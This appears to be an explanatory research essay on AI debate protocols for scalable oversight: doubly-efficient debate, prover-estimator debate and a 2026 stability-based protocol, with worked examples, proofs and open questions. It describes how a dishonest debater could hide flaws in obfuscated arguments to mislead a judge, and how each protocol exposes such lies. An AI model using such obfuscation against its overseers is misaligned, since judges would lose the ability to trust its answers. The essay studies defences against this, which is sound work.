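### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes out her entire argument. Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw in a part she hasn't spelled out, and Bob has enough time to check every step. An honest debater therefore has a winning strategy even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and following it takes little more effort than solving the problem.

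The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, people assess that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a clear flaw.

The number of assessments doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can be very large. It grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the conclusion depends on small changes in people's judgements. For K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million assessments. A more careful proof might reduce this considerably.

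The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out her entire argument. A lawyer can defend a contract by explaining only the clauses the other side questions, but a lawyer in Alice's position would have to justify every clause in advance. This rules out arguments that are too long to write down, which are the ones Irving and colleagues designed debate to handle.

### Estimating instead of refuting

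Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. She is the prover, who splits claims into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities. In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
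2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the claim would be true in that case. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
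5. Alice picks a part on which she thinks Bob is wrong. This part becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and this decision replaces the random draw. The evidence comes from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't adapt it to what Bob has said.

Alice also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who exposes a lie late in the debate gains more than she lost because of the lie.

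In earlier protocols, Bob had to find Alice's mistake. Here, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and she can't do this if she knows no more than he does. Suppose she claims that a computer program works. The program works only if all four of its functions work. Exactly one is broken, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the program a 0% chance of working and each function a 75% chance, because each is equally likely to be the broken one.

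Alice picks a function and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four, the function works and she gains 0.25. Otherwise it is broken and she loses 0.75, so her average gain is zero. She also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of 0%. Bob has therefore defeated an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her splits are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the whole. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, parts that are each wrong with probability at most ε give a combined answer that is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors in different parts are linked.

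In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of a majority of published papers. If two thirds of them support it, an opponent can overturn the result by reversing a random quarter of the supporting papers. Each supporting paper then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, while the result is certain to be wrong. No other choice does more damage for the same chance of error, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead requires all of its q parts to be true, the opponent only has to reverse one random part, and ρ is q.

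A small example shows how the rewards discourage Bob from lying. A claim needs support from two of three tests, and all three support it. Reversing two tests at random overturns the result, so each test has a 2/3 chance of being wrong and ρ is 1.5. With one split, the protocol multiplies the opening reward by 4/9, the reward after the split by 2/3, and the final reward by 1. Alice says the claim is true.

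| Bob's estimates | Alice's opening reward | After the split | After the judge's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the claim, then honest about the tests | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the claim, 60% for each test | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the last row, Bob keeps his story consistent by saying that two of the tests are wrong in 60% of cases. Each test then has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the judge exposes the error in whichever test Alice picks. Bob loses more by lying than by being honest, whether or not he changes his story.

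This doesn't work for an unstable argument. Suppose all 100 functions in a program work, but Bob says that exactly one is broken and that he doesn't know which. He can give the program a 0% chance of working while giving every function 99%. Whichever function Alice picks, she can show only that he was wrong by one percentage point. She is telling the truth, but her position looks almost the same as the liar's in the example with four functions.

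Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. An honest Alice can lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice win. Barnes has said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she originally gave. She had always seen the difficulty as telling some honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves that problem unsolved.

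A prover can often make an argument more stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The safety of the result then depends on whether the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, ten studies based on the same faulty data would look like strong support.

### What changed in the corrected version

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described the original version of the protocol, in which Bob could give each part a probability that depended on whether earlier parts were true. In the corrected version, he gives probabilities for whole combinations of parts, and the debate continues with his overall probability for the part that Alice picks.

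In the program with four functions, exactly one is broken, so Bob could correctly give the fourth a 0% chance of working if the first three work. But if the debate continued with the fourth function alone and kept this 0%, Alice could say that it was too low. She would gain on average, because the function works in three cases out of four, even though Bob had made no mistake. Using his overall probability for the fourth function, 75%, would remove this opportunity.

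The correction also extended the stability condition from errors up to a chosen size to errors of every size.

Probabilities for whole combinations require a lot of computation, because q parts have 2^q combinations. The bound on Bob's effort grows with 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four parts, about a billion for ten and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99. The protocol is therefore practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

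The proof also doesn't give Bob a way to find good probabilities. It starts with a uniform guess and corrects it wherever Alice could distinguish it from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure on a question whose answer is unknown. The proof shows only that a good strategy of limited size exists, and Bob would have to learn it through training.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and its conditions are strict. With five levels of splits, ρ = 4 and a target of 95% correct answers, the theorem requires that Alice's splits be stable on all but about one question in 400,000. The same limit applies to questions with a part she can't answer. The protocol might work well when these conditions don't hold, but nobody has shown that it does.

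### Who commits first and who speaks first

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers most questions correctly in a Stackelberg equilibrium where she leads. She commits to a complete plan for answering, splitting and choosing parts in every possible debate.

Alice can commit to her strategy first because honesty works against every Bob, however much computing power he has, so she loses nothing if he knows it. Bob's strategy depends on hers because the proof constructs his probabilities by repeatedly testing whether Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Those probabilities might fail against a different Alice, who might notice different errors.

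Alice still has to commit first, even though von Neumann's theorem lets a player who randomises well safely announce the odds of each choice. This is because the theorem on prover-estimator debate gives Bob a good reply to each single strategy Alice might use, but not to a secret random choice among several.

Debaters can commit to strategies in a different order from the one in which they speak. Alice fixes her strategy before Bob fixes his, but she speaks both before and after him in each round. She splits the claim, he gives his probabilities, and she then picks a part. Similarly, a chess player can prepare for an opponent's habits whether playing White or Black.

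The order of messages also matters because it stops one debater from profiting every time the other learns something. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 50%, then sees how Alice splits it and reasonably moves to 70%. If Alice could wait for the new estimate before calling the old one too low, she would profit from the change. The protocol has her make that call before he revises his estimate, so she profits only if she can predict which way he will move. If his estimates already use all the available information, his moves aren't predictable.

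In training, commitment means that Alice must always learn from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't ask Bob for probabilities. It works for the same class of stable arguments:

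1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Her answers have to add up to her claim under a rule agreed in advance, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities that he has calculated in step 3. This part becomes the new claim.
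5. After d levels of splits, the judge checks the last part. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity. A set of parts is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change the conclusion. Bob gives every part a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight across all parts, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable when Alice's answers are correct.

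Bob can also use these weights to choose a part. If Alice's claim is false, the parts she has answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion from false to true. Their combined weight is at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. So if Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

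### The majority example with 99 papers

When Alice claims the support of two thirds of the papers, the sensitivity is 4, the inverse of Bob's one-in-four chance of catching a lie. With exactly 99 papers, she needs 50 for a majority, and the figures depend on how many she claims:

| Papers Alice counts as support | Papers she must have misreported if there is no majority | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking one |
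|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Exaggerating her support doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because she then has to misreport more papers. If she claims a bare majority, she needs to misreport only one paper, but Bob can reject the claim as too sensitive.

The same rule applies to an honest Alice. If the limit is 4, she needs at least 66 supporting papers. With 65, the sensitivity is 4.06 and she loses, although a clear majority supports her.

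Now suppose each paper's reliability is itself a claim that Alice has to split into 99 parts, and so on for five levels. The argument then has 99⁵ parts at the bottom level, or about 9.5 billion. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, Bob's chance of following a wrong answer to the bottom level is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Each attempt needs only one decision by the judge.

About 1,024 attempts would expose a liar with a probability of at least 63%, and about 4,700 would raise this to 99%. For an n-bit question, Li and colleagues use a number of attempts proportional to ρᵈ log n, so the chance of missing a lie shrinks as questions get longer.

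The calculation assumes that the judge never makes a random mistake. An honest Alice then wins every attempt, so a single loss exposes a liar. If the judge instead wrongly rejected 1% of true parts, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 attempts. A liar caught at the minimum rate would lose only about five more, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

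Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, but the two guarantees differ in strength. If a suitable split exists and Alice can answer all its parts, she is certain to win by being honest, whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better. Bob's procedure also works against every possible lie, but he is almost certain to succeed only after many attempts.

If Bob recognised a paper that Alice had misreported, he would do better in a single attempt by picking it than by choosing at random. His procedure is therefore close to dominant only in the repeated game, where it already wins nearly every time.

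The 2026 protocol's guarantee covers each question, whereas prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, guarantees good results only on average. In prover-estimator debate, Alice could be reliable overall but consistently wrong about one rare kind of question. In the 2026 protocol, Bob's chance of exposing her is at least the same fixed minimum on every question.

Bob's job is also much simpler. If the agreed rule for combining parts is precise, as with a majority vote, a computer program could calculate the weights and choose a part. Bob would need to understand the argument's structure but wouldn't need to know anything about its subject. For more complicated rules, the calculation can be difficult, because q parts can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks.

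### What the lower bound assumes

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do substantially better. If an argument has d levels and every split in it has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then determining with probability 1 − ε whether the conclusion is true takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions about human judgement. For five levels, a sensitivity of 4 and 90% reliability, the minimum is about 819 questions.

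The count includes the questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it. The judge in that protocol checks only one step, but Bob has to consider every step first.

The bound treats human judgement as a black box. A checker may ask for any judgement, and may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but can't learn anything about how people reach their judgements. The proof also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different and that any answer could be wrong independently of the others. If 99 parts depended on the same fact, checking that fact once would be enough.

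Real debaters know a lot about which claims are likely to be false. For example, if Bob has read many scientific papers, he might suspect one with a tiny sample and a surprising result. The lower bound doesn't rule out protocols that use such knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or depart from the black-box assumption in some other way, but they don't have such a protocol.

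### What is lost along with symmetry

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have practical reasons for recommending different jobs. On an open-ended task, such as writing a program, somebody has to propose a solution before anyone can criticise it. It makes sense for Alice to propose the solution and provide evidence for it, while Bob looks for flaws and judges how convincing the evidence is. If Bob is reviewing code and can't find a bug, he can still ask for more tests. Alice then has to provide enough of them to show that the program probably works, even if some tests are misleading.

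The disadvantage is that the rules no longer guarantee each debater an even chance at equilibrium. The balance depends on how the designer sets the rules, and in these protocols mainly on the limit ρ. Alice loses on many true claims if ρ is too low, but raising it steeply increases the number of attempts. With five levels, raising ρ from 4 to 10 increases the basic number of attempts from 1,024 to 100,000.

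Giving the debaters different jobs also complicates self-play. One network can still play both parts, but getting better at splitting claims doesn't necessarily make it better at estimating probabilities. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob may learn little from winning or losing, because he loses every debate against an honest Alice however he plays. Replacing Bob with a fixed program would avoid this problem, but the program couldn't use the knowledge that might help a trained debater find flaws faster.

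Debaters with different jobs may still need equal ability. In the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving explains that prover-estimator debate requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might see errors in Bob's probabilities that he couldn't avoid. Irving suggests letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or everything she has read. The 2026 protocol depends less on equal ability, because Bob never has to judge whether a part is true.

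The theoretical case for asymmetric roles is convincing because they solve a problem that equal ability alone can't. The claims about training are much less certain. Li and colleagues cite no experiment for their view that dominant strategies make training more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues haven't tested their advice to update Bob more often than Alice. They also suggest reading Bob's estimates from the probabilities a language model gives to its own words, but haven't tested whether these would be accurate enough.

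It is also unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software. Scientific claims backed by many independent studies are more likely to have stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and that relying on independent lines of evidence might have made their arguments more stable.

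Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to show whether obfuscated arguments are a serious problem in practice. Barnes would like experiments in which well-trained judges study each debate closely, and would check whether they are right almost every time, not just slightly more often than without debate. Jacob Pfau proposes a test in which debaters who have read a textbook argue about whether it uses one theorem to prove another. The judge hasn't seen the textbook's proof, and a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to explain why the textbook would have used the proof it did.
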